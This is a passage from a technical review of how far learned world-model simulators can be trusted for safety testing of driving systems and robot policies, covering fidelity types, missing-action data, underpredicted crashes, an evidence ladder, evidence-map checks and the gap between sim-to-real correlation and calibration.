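If the remaining uncertainty is too large for the intended use, the team can make a narrower claim and use the traffic model only to find dangerous cut-ins for track tests. The engineers could still miss a dangerous situation because of an error in the model, but they would not count a simulated pass as evidence that the car is safe.

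## Which kind of fidelity a safety verdict depends on

Engineers assessing a simulator's credibility have to decide which aspects of it to compare with reality. A closed-loop safety verdict depends mainly on whether the simulated world responds correctly to the tested system's actions, and on whether the system acts in simulation as it would on a real road. Developers of learned simulators often report how realistic the video looks, which matters less to the verdict.

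### Four kinds of fidelity

Fidelity is agreement between simulation and reality in a named respect. For a system that drives by camera, engineers can check four kinds:

- **Appearance:** simulated images look like real ones.
- **Response to actions:** after a given action, the simulated scene changes as a real one would.
- **Outputs:** the tested system produces the same output, such as a steering angle, for a simulated image as for a matching real one.
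- **Evidence:** the tested system relies on the same parts of the image in both cases.

A simulator can do well on one kind of fidelity and badly on another. Suppose engineers are testing whether a car brakes behind a stationary van. The simulator draws a street that people can't tell from a real one, but the van drives off whenever the car fails to brake. A dangerous car passes the test because the simulator responds wrongly to the car's behavior, even though the street looks real.

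Now suppose the engineers fix this, so that a car that doesn't brake hits the van. The simulator now responds correctly to the car's actions, but it may still draw the van with too much contrast, so that the tested system brakes half a second earlier than it would behind a real van.

The system's outputs in simulation and in reality can also match for different reasons. If the image generator leaves a faint halo around vehicles, the system might brake for the halo in simulation and for a van's outline in reality. The safety verdict is correct on a clear day, but in fog a real van's outline fades and the halo may not, so the system could brake in simulation and hit the van on the road.

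The appearance of a simulated scene matters to a safety verdict only through its effect on the tested system. A crude drawing would be enough if the system reacted to it as it reacts to a real street. How accurately the simulator responds to the system's actions matters in every closed-loop test, and it's the kind of fidelity that training data is least likely to support.

### Actions that the log doesn't contain

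A driving world model estimates *p*(*o′* | *o*, *a*), the probability of the next observation given the current one and an action. It usually learns from logs of real drives, so its estimates are reliable only for combinations of observation and action that appear in those logs. Oefinger and colleagues call the lack of data on other combinations the "action-coverage gap".

Suppose a log contains 10,000 occasions on which something blocked the lane ahead. The drivers were careful, so they braked 9,990 times and swerved only 10 times, always into an empty lane. None of the swerves ended in a collision. Engineers then test a faulty driving system that swerves on 2,000 of 10,000 such occasions without checking the next lane. To judge it, the model needs

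*p*(collision | lane blocked, next lane occupied, swerve),

but the log contains no such case. The nearest cases are the ten safe swerves, and a model that generalises from them will predict that swerving is safe.

Ten swerves would be too few even if they were the right kind, because ten without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 26%. The bigger problem is that the drivers swerved only into empty lanes, so a log ten times as long from the same drivers would contain about 100 swerves and still none into an occupied lane.

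Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, measure coverage with a ratio:

α(*x*, *a*) = π(*a* | *x*) / π_b(*a* | *x*).

The numerator is how often the new system takes action *a* in scene *x*, and the denominator is how often the people or robots in the log did. In the example, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.001 = 200 for swerving and about 0.8 for braking. If none of them ever took that action in that scene, the denominator is zero and the ratio has no finite value.

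Rare actions and missing actions in training data need different remedies. Kim and colleagues trained small video models to help a robot choose how to push a block across a table, and varied the share of training clips that showed actions other than the robot's default. They scored the choices by "regret", which is 0 for the best available action and 1 for a random one. In the simulated version of the task, when that share was 5%, giving those clips more weight in training reduced regret from 0.25 to 0.17. At 0.5%, the extra weight made no difference, and regret stayed above 0.7. Adding 300 new clips of the missing actions reduced it to 0.29, while adding 300 clips of the robot's usual behaviour reduced it to 0.38. The extra weight did help at the 0.5% level in two other tasks, so a few examples are sometimes enough.

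For a driving simulator, this suggests recording the tested system's unusual actions on a track and adding them to the training data. Some of these actions are too dangerous to record. *BranchDrive* (2026) offers a substitute, a dataset in which an engineered simulator runs several actions for the tested car from the same traffic situation. Developers can compare a world model's predictions with all of these outcomes, whereas a real log contains only one. But the comparison can't show that the engineered simulator is right, and the paper doesn't present the dataset as evidence of what would happen on a real road.

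The gap can also widen during a test. *HelloWorld* (2026), a report on a driving world model, describes connecting the model to a driving system in a closed loop. As the car leaves the recorded path, the driving system plans from generated images, and the world model generates new images from its own earlier ones and a path that nobody drove. The inputs to both become increasingly unlike any recording.

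### Crashes that turn into near misses

Driving logs contain few crashes and few strange actions. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, measures how the shortage of crashes affects a model's predictions. The researchers took 100 dashcam recordings of real accidents involving the car carrying the camera. They gave each world model one image from shortly before the crash and the path the car actually took, but no information about how other road users would move. They then watched the generated videos and noted which contained a collision.

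When the prediction started half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9 of the 100 scenes, and GEM, another driving world model, in 12. A model the researchers trained themselves, on a roughly even mixture of routine driving and accident videos, generated a collision in 86.

The researchers sorted the missing crashes by what prevented the collision in the video. Most often, for both Vista and GEM, the simulated car left the path it was meant to follow, for example by stopping. In other videos, the two vehicles moved at the same speed so that the gap never closed, or the whole scene froze. These two groups made up nearly two-thirds of all the scenes. In the rest, the other road user changed course or speed, or disappeared, as a van crossing the car's path did in one of Vista's videos.

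Any of these errors could turn a failed test into a pass. Departures from the commanded path are especially troublesome, because a model may keep the car on that path in ordinary driving but not when the path leads to a crash. The average error over ordinary manoeuvres wouldn't show this.

The researchers' own model had an advantage because it had trained on other videos from the collection that supplied the 100 test scenes. It also generated collisions in 4 of 50 harmless clips from that collection, compared with 1 of 50 for each of the other two models. On 100 harmless clips from nuScenes, a standard set of routine driving recordings, no model generated collisions in more than 1%. Even that rate would matter in a large test. If 100 of 100,000 simulated situations should end in a crash, the researchers' model would show 86 of them, along with about 1,000 crashes that shouldn't happen. It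 would be expensive for engineers to sort through them all, but dangerous to rely on a test that misses 91 of the 100.

The researchers also checked whether the missing crashes affected decisions. In six trials, they drove a research van towards a pedestrian dummy and used each model to compare braking with driving on. At 30 moments when the dummy was entering the van's path, Vista's predictions favoured braking 9 times, while the accident-trained model's predictions favoured it all 30 times. The accident-trained model's predictions also favoured braking too early, at 3 of 30 moments before the dummy moved. Six trials are a small sample, but the difference is large.

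Besides including some crashes, a simulator must produce each outcome about as often as it really happens. *CaliBench* (2026) tests six general-purpose video models on this, using nine scenes with known odds, such as a roulette wheel. Across 32 videos of each scene, the models kept producing a small subset of the possible outcomes. If a driving simulator did the same, drivers who fail to give way once in 50 encounters might always give way in simulation.

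### Traffic around a car that the model doesn't control

Learned traffic models, which move vehicles on a map without drawing them, have a related problem with response. Rahmani and colleagues distinguish centralised methods, in which one model moves every vehicle, from decentralised ones, in which each vehicle has its own model. A centralised model learns to move all the vehicles together, including the one that the driving system will take over during a test. The model then has to move the others in response to a car it no longer controls.

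*Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi et al., 2025) gives an example from the model TrafficBots V1.5. A car approaches a junction as the light turns yellow. When the model controls all the traffic, the car drives through and so does the car behind. When the researchers make the first car follow its recorded path, it stops for the light, and the car behind runs into it. A driving system trained in this simulator would learn not to stop at yellow lights, and a system that stopped correctly would fail a safety test because the car behind would hit it.

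To find out how common this is, the researchers ran 4,393 recorded scenarios twice, once with the model controlling every vehicle and once with the car that had made the recording replaying its real path. They scored the traffic's realism with a public competition's measure, which combines nine quantities such as speed, distance to the nearest object and collisions. They counted a scenario as "confused" if the replay lowered the score by more than 0.05, either for all the vehicles or for all except the replayed car.

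| Traffic model | Realism score with full control | Confused scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| TrafficBots V1.5 with control dropout | 0.655 | 7.2% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

The researchers' remedy is control dropout. During training, they picked vehicles at random, with a probability of 0.1, and moved them along their recorded paths instead of the paths the model predicted. This trained the model to react to vehicles it didn't control. Control dropout more than halved the share of confused scenarios and barely changed the realism score.

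A team choosing between TrafficBots and GUMP by realism score would pick the one that handles an outside driver worse. But SMART had the best realism score and was almost never confused, so a high score doesn't always come with this weakness. The researchers attribute SMART's result to open-loop training, in which a model predicts each step from recorded positions instead of its own earlier predictions, but they didn't train SMART both ways to confirm this.

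The result also depends on which vehicles engineers score. The competition scores only some of them and can leave out vehicles that directly affect the tested car. When the researchers added those vehicles, the share of confused scenarios for TrafficBots rose from 16.7% to 24.8%. The added vehicles matter most for a safety verdict because they are the ones the tested car could hit.

Even these figures probably understate the problem for a faulty driving system. The replayed car did what a real driver had done, so the only change was that the model no longer controlled it. A system that swerves without looking would also expose the model to actions missing from its log. Engineers couldn't score the simulated traffic against the recording in that case, because the real drivers had reacted to a different manoeuvre.

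### The five-level ladder

Oefinger and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, propose five levels of evidence for world models used in closed-loop tests. They adapted the levels from methods for accrediting engineered simulators and from road-vehicle safety standards. To reach a level, a simulator must also meet the requirements of every level below it.

| Level | What engineers may claim | Evidence they need |
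|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | The world looks plausible | Scores for the realism of the video |
| L1, action-robust | Different actions have correspondingly different results | Generated runs that vary with the commanded action |
| L2, envelope-declared | Verdicts are valid within a declared training envelope and for a declared length of time | The envelope, a limit on how far runs drift, checks against real behaviour, and detection and refusal of inputs outside the envelope |
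| L3, failure-attributable | Engineers can tell whether the simulator or the tested system caused a failure at or beyond the envelope's boundary | Recognisable signs of failure outside the envelope, and a procedure for assigning the cause |
| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Within the envelope, a good result in simulation predicts a good result in reality | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

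A simulator's verdicts aren't valid at L0 or L1. A simulator in which the car turns left on command can pass L1 even if the car turns twice as sharply as a real one. Verdicts become valid at L2, where engineers compare the simulator's reactions with real measurements. At L2 and every higher level, a verdict counts as evidence only if it comes from inside the envelope.

The ladder covers appearance and response but has no level for the tested system's outputs or the evidence behind them. A simulator that makes vans too easy to see could respond correctly to every action and meet the requirements up to L3, because the attribution procedure investigates failures and this error produces false passes. Only the L4 comparison with real outcomes would be likely to reveal the error. Oefinger and colleagues say they haven't yet tested whether the five levels are sufficient or in the right order.

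### Vista and Epona on the ladder

Oefinger and colleagues tried out the lower levels on Vista and Epona with 400 clips from nuScenes, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres. Each model received a path to follow and generated a video. A trained network then estimated the car's manoeuvre and path from the video.

The main measure for L0 was the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). A separate trained network turns each video into a list of features, and FVD measures how far the features of the generated videos, as a group, are from those of real videos. Because FVD compares groups, it can't detect an error such as swapping all the "turn left" videos with the "turn right" videos, however serious that error is for a test.

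| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| A version of FVD that is more sensitive to motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Share of videos with the commanded manoeuvre | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Share of videos that end within 3 metres of the commanded endpoint | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Usable horizon | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

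The usable horizon is the longest time for which the average distance from the commanded path stays within 1.8 metres, half the width of an American lane. Epona's is twice as long as Vista's but still short for many tests. A car braking from 80 km/h at 5 metres per second squared needs about 4.4 seconds to stop, so Epona would pass its usable horizon before the car stopped.

Both models pass L1 because the rule requires only that they carry out the commanded manoeuvre significantly more often than chance, which is one time in eight. Vista passes even though its car makes the wrong manoeuvre in two-thirds of the videos. A developer who reported only that a simulator had "cleared L1" would give customers a much better impression than these results justify.

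### Why the better-looking model followed commands worse

Vista scores better on FVD, a measure of video quality, but Epona follows commands better. Engineers who chose between them by video quality would pick the one less suited to testing.

The reversal is clearer on some measures than on others. The two FVD scores differ by only about 5%, which is weak evidence for ranking the models. The difference is clearer on the motion-sensitive version. But Epona does slightly better on a third L0 measure, which compares the paths of the cars in generated and real videos, scoring 2.59 to Vista's 2.72. The two models also differ in too many ways for the trial to show why one is better at each task. Vista's videos came from an earlier benchmark, while Oefinger and colleagues generated Epona's through an adapter that converted the commands into Epona's format.

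The trial compared only two models, so it can show that video quality and response sometimes diverge, but not how often. Other experiments make it less likely that the divergence was due to chance. Kim and colleagues' standard model had a much better FVD than their improved one, 22 compared with 80, but led to 3.1 times as much regret. They measured FVD on clips of actions found in the log, which were mostly what the standard model had trained on. In the crash experiment, the accident-trained model's videos of routine driving were about as realistic as those from Vista and GEM, or more so, yet it reproduced seven to ten times as many of the real collisions.

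The measurements of Vista and Epona all depend on the network that estimated what the car did. On real footage, it identified about 94% of manoeuvres correctly. Its average path error of 0.77 metres is large compared with the 1.8-metre limit that defines the usable horizon, so the horizons are approximate, but it is smaller than the 2.2-metre difference between the two models' average distances. Distortions in generated video could make the network less accurate, but they probably don't explain Vista's worse result, because its videos scored as closer to real footage than Epona's.

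Other developers rely on similar networks. *CausalDrive* (2026), for example, uses a trained tracker to estimate the car's path from the images a driving world model generates, and reports how well the model follows commands on that basis. Researchers can avoid such networks by watching the videos themselves, as the team that studied crashes did. People can reliably tell whether a car hit a van, but they can't judge by eye whether it was 1.5 or 2 metres from its commanded path.

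The trial ends partway through L2. Oefinger and colleagues measured the usable horizon, but they compared the generated path with the command rather than with the motion of a real car given the same command. They also didn't test whether either model could detect and reject inputs outside its training envelope. More computing power wouldn't complete the ladder, because the remaining steps need detection methods, real measurements and records of real failures.

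### Detecting and refusing a test

Several groups have built parts of what a simulator would need to detect and refuse unsuitable tests, mostly for robot arms. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) describes a video model that estimates its own uncertainty for each part of the image. In trials with a real arm in a toy kitchen, its estimated uncertainty rose and the video got worse when the researchers used lighting that the model hadn't trained on.

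*SC3-Eval* (2026) goes further and ends a simulated run when it becomes unreliable, before the errors affect the score. It uses one world model both to predict video from actions and to infer actions from video, then checks whether the inferred actions match the commanded ones. This could catch a simulated car that stops when commanded to drive on. It would be less likely to catch a van that vanishes while the car follows its commanded path, because the inferred action would still match the command.

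Kim and colleagues base their warning on the training data instead of the model's own confidence, because generative models can be confident about situations far from anything in their data. Their "certificate" combines an estimate of the model's error with the coverage ratio α. A decision passes if, after allowing for both, no well-covered alternative could be better by more than a set tolerance. On the simulated table task, 22% of decisions passed, with an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. When they instead chose the 22% of decisions with the most accurate-looking video, the average regret was 0.49, worse than the 0.26 for the rest.

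The certificate is designed for choosing a robot's next action, so a developer would have to adapt it before using it to accept or refuse safety verdicts. Only 4% of decisions passed when 0.5% of the training clips showed unusual actions, and 37% passed when 25% of the clips did. A driving simulator with similar pass rates would leave most of a test programme without a verdict.

Engineers also need a rule for counting refused tests. Suppose a car passes 940 of 1,000 simulated tests and fails 10, and the simulator refuses the other 50. Dropping the refusals gives a failure rate of about 1%, but the rate across all 1,000 tests could be from 1% to 6%. The refused tests are more likely to involve unusual manoeuvres, which are often the dangerous ones. The engineers should run those 50 tests on a track or report the full range.

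### Whether the system used the same evidence

When engineers have a real image that matches a simulated one, they can run the tested system on both and compare the outputs. Even if the outputs agree, it matters what produced them, because engineers use simulators mostly for scenes they have no real images of. If the system relies on the same evidence in both images of each matched pair, engineers have some reason to expect its outputs to be right in those other scenes too.

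Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, developed a way to measure this. "Mechanism parity" is their term for a system using the same evidence in real and simulated images. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the perception system on an image and record its output.
2. Change the image's pixels, by as little as possible, until the output moves by about 0.1. For a system that predicts steering, for example, this means a slightly different steering value.
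3. Record how much each pixel had to change. The result is an evidence map, with high values where small changes to the image matter to the output.
4. Do the same for the matching image, reduce both maps to a 16-by-16 grid, and calculate the distance between them:

*D* = (1/256) Σ (*M*_real − *M*_sim)².

The sum runs over the 256 squares of the grid, and a smaller *D* means more similar evidence. A second version of the measure groups the squares by what they contain, such as road, sky or poles, so engineers can see which of these the system started or stopped relying on.

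The researchers applied this to 96 pairs of images. The real images came from KITTI, a set of driving recordings made in Germany. For each real image, ten image generators produced a counterpart from the layout of Virtual KITTI 2, an engineered copy of the same drives with the same camera positions. The generators were versions of one design with different training goals. The three perception systems, which the researchers kept fixed, predicted a steering angle, the drivable area, and the lane lines.

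Agreement between outputs poorly predicted agreement between evidence maps. The rank correlations were +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines, where −1 would mean that closer outputs always came with closer maps and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. For steering, closer outputs tended slightly to come with less similar maps. The relationships were similarly weak on 60 pairs from two other drives in the same collection.

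In 426 of 2,880 cases (14.8%), a generated image did well on appearance and outputs but badly on evidence. The paper defined "well" and "badly" by ranking the cases against each other, and it calculated that 13.5% would fall into this group if the rankings were unrelated. The result is therefore more useful as a list of images for engineers to inspect than as an estimate of how often simulators mislead. The appearance ranking also measured how closely a generated image resembled the engineered Virtual KITTI image, not the real photograph.

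### A planted cue, and what the evidence maps miss

A faulty measure would also produce weak correlations, since random maps wouldn't match the outputs either. Safaei and colleagues therefore set up a case where they knew the right answer. They added a small patch to one corner of the images and trained two copies of the steering network. One copy learned to steer by the brightness of the patch. The other saw the same patches during training, but their brightness was unrelated to the correct steering, so it still had to steer by the road.

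On 60 new images, the researchers set the patch's brightness to encode the original network's prediction. Both copies' outputs then agreed equally well with the original's, but their evidence maps differed. The copy that steered by the patch had 3.5 times as much of its evidence there as expected by chance, compared with 0.7 times for the other copy. The patch-steered copy's distance *D* from the original network was 2.1 times the other copy's.

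In this control, the researchers changed the network and not the simulated scene. It therefore shows that the method can detect a network that steers for the wrong reason, but it doesn't directly show that the method can detect a simulator that adds misleading cues, such as the halo around the van. In a preliminary experiment, they planted such cues in generated images and found no significant response, which they attribute to the simplified version of the method they used there. They also couldn't build a similar control for the drivable-area and lane-line systems.

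The evidence maps also depend on how researchers calculate them. When Safaei and colleagues used another standard technique, the two sets of distances agreed closely for the drivable area, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but hardly at all for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). For those two of the three systems, engineers can't rely on the distances to judge which generator is better. One generator whose images had visibly failed had the best average score of all ten on the grouped measure for lane lines. Outputs remained a poor guide to evidence with either technique.

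Training generators to reduce the distance didn't work either. The researchers trained nine generators with extra goals, including three that targeted the distance itself and three that also targeted the grouped version. None was significantly better on these measures than the plain generator. An earlier study by the same group reported an improvement with a lighter form of adjustment, and the new study can't explain the difference.

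Safaei and colleagues recommend using a large distance as a reason to inspect a simulated scene or withhold its result, but a small distance doesn't make the simulator safe to rely on. The check takes only about 50 minutes of computing for the whole set of images. However, it uses single images from one camera, so it can't show whether a van drives off when the tested car fails to brake. Engineers have to test how the simulator responds to the car's actions separately, using measurements of what real vehicles and drivers do.

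## Whether verdicts in a learned simulator hold in reality

Engineers can also test a simulator's verdicts directly, by running the same AI systems in the simulator and in the real world and comparing the results. The top level of Oefinger and colleagues' ladder requires this evidence. The comparison covers appearance, response and scoring together, so it can reveal errors that nobody thought to look for. Robotics researchers have published several such comparisons since 2025, and mostly found that systems which succeed more often in simulation also succeed more often in reality. There is much less evidence about whether unsafe behaviour in simulation matches unsafe behaviour in reality.

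### How the comparison works

The systems under test in these studies are robot policies, trained networks that turn camera images into movements of an arm, usually to carry out a short instruction. A typical comparison has these steps:

1. Researchers choose several policies, preferably some good and some bad.
2. They run each policy many times on a real robot, save the first camera image of every trial, and record whether the robot succeeded.
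3. They start the simulator from the same images and run each policy in a closed loop until time runs out.
4. A person or a trained model watches the generated videos and scores them.
5. The researchers calculate each policy's simulated and real success rates and measure how well they agree.

The reference in step 2 has to be the real world. Ariq and Ahmad compared their learned models with a physics engine, which tests how well a model copies that engine. If the engine is wrong about friction, a perfect copy of it will be wrong too.

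Suppose there are *K* policies, and policy *i* has a success rate of *sᵢ* in reality and *ŝᵢ* in the simulator. Researchers commonly use four measures of agreement.

| Measure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, *r* | Σ(*ŝᵢ* − mean *ŝ*)(*sᵢ* − mean *s*) / √[Σ(*ŝᵢ* − mean *ŝ*)² × Σ(*sᵢ* − mean *s*)²] | Do simulated and real rates rise and fall together, along a straight line? |
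| Spearman rank correlation, ρ | The same formula, applied to the policies' ranks | Does the simulator put the policies in the right order? |
| Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) | For each policy, the largest real gap to any policy that the simulator wrongly orders against it, averaged over all policies | When the order is wrong, how much real performance is at stake? |
| Mean bias | Σ(*ŝᵢ* − *sᵢ*) / *K* | Is the simulator too optimistic or too pessimistic on average? |

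Both correlations run from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the other two, 0 is best.

The measures can differ widely on the same results. Suppose three policies succeed in 50%, 52% and 80% of real trials, and in 60%, 58% and 85% of simulated ones. The Pearson correlation is 0.99, but the rank correlation is only 0.5 because the simulator reverses the order of the first two policies. Those two are nearly equal in reality, so the MMRV is just 0.013. The mean bias is +7 percentage points. A team using this simulator would choose the best policy but underestimate how often each policy fails.

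### Two tests on a shared robot benchmark

RoboArena is a public benchmark with a leaderboard of policies tested on real robot arms. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the leaderboard in a video world model. They trained the model on DROID, a large collection of recordings from the same type of robot set-up, and ran eight policies in it, starting each run from the first images of a RoboArena trial. They generated 4,186 runs of 30 seconds each, which took about 100 hours on one high-end processor. GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, scored each run from 0 to 5.

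The average scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard. The order was almost entirely right, since swapping two neighbours in a list of eight gives a rank correlation of 0.976. Eight policies are a small sample, but the lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval for the Pearson correlation is still about 0.94.

The agreement depends partly on the scoring. Objects in the generated videos sometimes fell apart or changed shape when the gripper touched them. The scoring rules gave a policy 3 points when this happened, so that it wouldn't lose all credit because of the simulator's mistake. When Jeon and colleagues counted only successes, the Pearson correlation fell to 0.901. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the correlation was 0.944 with partial credit and 0.876 when only successes counted. Partial credit makes sense for ranking policies,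 but a safety test has no equivalent, because if a glass dissolves when the gripper hits it, nobody knows whether a real glass would have broken.

The judge, GPT-4o, also scored runs too high. On about 100 runs that people scored as well, its scores averaged one point higher than theirs, and it sometimes reported success when almost nothing in the scene had moved. Adding exactly one point to every run's score would not have changed the correlation.

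The researchers also edited the starting images to place the robot in a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and six other unusual settings. The scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard, so the new backgrounds barely changed the simulator's ranking. The result can't show whether these backgrounds would change the real ranking, because the leaderboard comes from robots run in ordinary settings.

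*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested another world model, HF-WM, on six RoboArena policies, using the same 90 sessions for each. GPT-5 judged from the generated videos whether the robot had succeeded. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real results was 0.983, and the rank correlation was 0.956. The MMRV was 0.002 because the only ordering error was a simulated tie between two policies whose real results differed by one success.

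HF-WM's success rates were also close to the real ones, differing by 2.41 percentage points on average, or about two sessions in 90. This is the best evidence in these studies that a learned simulator can get both success rates and rankings right.

However, the test was probably easier than a closed-loop one. Tu and colleagues gave the model the first image and the policy's sequence of actions. If those actions came from the real session, as this description suggests, the policy never reacted to the generated images, so errors in them couldn't affect its later actions. The actions could also reveal what had really happened, since an arm that goes back for a second attempt has probably missed the first time.

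A simulator can also match the real number of successes while being wrong about individual sessions, if its errors cancel out. For example, if a policy succeeds in 45 of 90 real sessions, a simulator can show 45 successes while reporting ten of the real failures as successes and ten of the real successes as failures. These errors matter more for investigating a particular failure than for ranking policies.

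### Household tasks and surgical stitching

In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) built smaller world models, each for a single task. The tasks in their comparison were pushing a T-shaped block into position, threading a rope through clips, placing a mug on a plate, and sweeping small pieces into a tray. For each task, one person spent about six hours recording a robot handling the objects. They then tested four types of policy from 20 starting arrangements, both in the simulator and on the real robot. They report strong positive correlations between simulated and real scores on all four tasks, with simulated scores slightly too high on three of them.

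Two choices made strong correlations more likely. First, the researchers included partly trained versions of each policy as well as the finished ones. This helps a team decide when to stop training, but it probably widened the range of scores. A simulator with errors of 10 points can easily separate policies that succeed 20% and 90% of the time, but not policies at 85% and 90%. Second, the starting arrangements came from the same distribution as the simulator's training data, so the comparison can't show how the simulator performs outside that distribution.

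Surgery is a harder test because engineered simulators model soft tissue poorly. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) adapted a general-purpose world model from NVIDIA to a surgical robot and tested it on four stitching tasks on a practice pad, such as picking up a needle and tying a knot. Running half-trained and fully trained versions of three policies on each task gave 24 pairs of simulated and real success rates. Each real rate came from ten trials. The researchers simulated every trial three times with different random seeds, and two people scored the videos.

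Across all 24 pairs, the Pearson correlation was 0.718. Part of the disagreement must be due to chance, because a policy with a true success rate of 50% can easily succeed in anywhere from two to eight of ten trials. Even a perfect simulator would therefore not reach a correlation of 1.

The larger problem was that the simulator was too optimistic. In one kind of error, a needle "snapped" into a gripper that was in the wrong position to hold it. The opposite error, a needle falling out of a good grip, was less common. Zbinden and colleagues first trained the simulator only on successful recordings, then added recordings of failures. The table gives averages over the four tasks.

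| Training data and scoring | Pearson correlation | MMRV | Mean bias in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only, scored by people | 0.62 | 0.15 | +0.325 |
| Successes and failures, scored by people | 0.71 | 0.13 | +0.140 |
| Successes and failures, scored by a trained classifier | 0.67 | 0.10 | +0.153 |

Adding failures reduced the simulator's overestimate of success from more than 32 percentage points to 14, but barely changed the MMRV, which measures how well the simulator ranks policies. A team that measured only ranking would have seen little difference between the two simulators.

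The classifier agreed with the two people about as closely as they agreed with each other. It also counted a run as a failure if something physically impossible happened before the robot succeeded. This rule didn't remove the optimism, probably because many of the simulator's mistakes look plausible.

The policies and the simulator were trained on the same recordings, all from one robot, so they could share blind spots that tests on that robot wouldn't reveal. The researchers also tested steps of a gallbladder removal on pig tissue, where one policy succeeded in seven of nine real trials and eight of nine simulated ones. Nine trials are too few to establish much, since seven successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 40% to 97%.

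Other world models also have trouble simulating failures. Tu and colleagues compared the movements in generated videos with the commanded movements, using 100 successful and 100 failed robot runs. The error was 0.445 on successes and 0.712 on failures for OSCAR, an earlier model, and 0.328 and 0.336 for HF-WM. To train HF-WM, they altered the actions in successful recordings, for example by making the gripper open too early, instead of collecting more failures. They then rewarded the model for videos that followed the altered actions and looked physically plausible. This is cheaper than recording real failures, but the plausibility reward comes from a trained model.

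### Agreement on success without agreement on safety

All four studies measured whether robots completed their tasks. A robot can complete a task unsafely, for instance by knocking over a glass on the way to a plate. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured success and safety separately, in simulation and on a real robot arm.

Each task had explicit safety rules, such as never toppling an object and always closing a jar before lifting it. In simulation, a program checked the rules at every step against the simulator's record of positions and contacts. The real-world comparison covered three policies on two kinds of task, taking an object from a cluttered table and opening a drawer. Some trials used the original set-up, and others changed the object's colour or position. This gave 12 combinations of policy and setting, each with 30 simulated and 30 real runs.

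| Rate compared across the 12 combinations | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| Task success | 0.91 |
| Success without breaking a safety rule | 0.88 |
| Breaking a safety rule | 0.09 |

The simulator predicted well which policies would complete the task, but it barely predicted how often they would break a rule. When it ranked one policy as breaking rules more often than another, it was right in only two of six cases. The violation rates don't support Peng and colleagues' conclusion that simulation predicts which policy is safer. That conclusion depends on the middle row of the table, where differences in success can outweigh differences in safety.

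Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 0.91 and 0.09. Treating the 12 combinations as independent gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.70 to 0.97 for success and −0.51 to 0.63 for violations. But the interval for violations is wide enough to include a moderate correlation. Thirty runs are also too few to estimate a low rate precisely, since a policy that breaks a rule 10% of the time could easily break it in anywhere from 0% to 20% of them.

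The comparison method may also have lowered the correlation for violations. The real scenes only roughly matched the simulated ones, and a human operator judged the real runs while a program judged the simulated ones. In the main simulated benchmark, no policy broke a rule on the cluttered-table tasks. If the same was true in this comparison, half of the simulated violation rates were zero, so they didn't differ between policies on those tasks.

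Physics also gives a reason to expect safety to be harder to predict than success. Success often depends on where an object ends up, and a robot can reach the same result by many slightly different movements. Safety can depend on a few millimetres or a brief contact, for example when a drawer might topple a cup. A simulator could therefore be accurate enough to predict success but not safety.

The simulator reproduced some unsafe behaviour. One policy opened the drawer only after knocking an object over, both in simulation and on the real robot. Engineers could therefore use such a simulator to find ways a policy fails, even if they can't rely on it to estimate how often.

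In the main benchmark, which was entirely simulated, success rate was a poor substitute for a measure of safety. Two policies completed nearly the same share of their tasks (32.0% and 31.8%) but broke a safety rule in 23.8% and 17.5% of runs, respectively. Policies without training on these tasks seemed safe in 78–83% of runs, but in half to four-fifths of those runs they never touched anything relevant to the task. Comparisons of simulated and real safety should therefore count violations only in runs where the robot engages with the task. Otherwise, a robot that engages with the task less often in simulation than in reality will look safer in simulation.

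### How far the result applies to learned simulators

Peng and colleagues used Isaac Sim and OmniGibson, which calculate contacts and fluids with a conventional physics engine, so they did not measure learned simulators. Their result still shows that correlation can be high for success and almost absent for safety, so developers of learned simulators can't use a high correlation for success as evidence of a high correlation for safety.

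A learned simulator could well do worse. In RoboWorld, the world model made errors mainly after the robot touched an object, which is when many safety violations occur. Training recordings also contain few accidents, and a person or a trained judge would have to spot each spill or collision in the generated video.

A learned simulator could do better on some tasks, because it learns from recordings of materials that engineers find hard to describe with equations, such as soft tissue. The four studies of learned simulators can't show whether it does, because they scored only success or progress. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the comparison with a learned simulator and report violations separately from success.

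### Why correlation is not calibration

A simulator is calibrated if its rates match the real ones, so that a simulated failure rate of 5% means a real rate of about 5%. Suppose that four policies have these failure rates:

| Policy | Simulated failure rate | Real failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 5% |
| B | 2% | 10% |
| C | 3% | 15% |
| D | 4% | 20% |

The Pearson and rank correlations are both 1 and the MMRV is 0, yet every real failure rate is five times the simulated one. A customer who requires a failure rate below 5% would accept all four policies on the simulated evidence, although none meets the requirement. Of the four measures, only the mean bias shows the problem, because the simulated rates are too low by an average of 10 percentage points. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the mean bias, such as when one rate is 10 points too high and another is 10 points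 too low.

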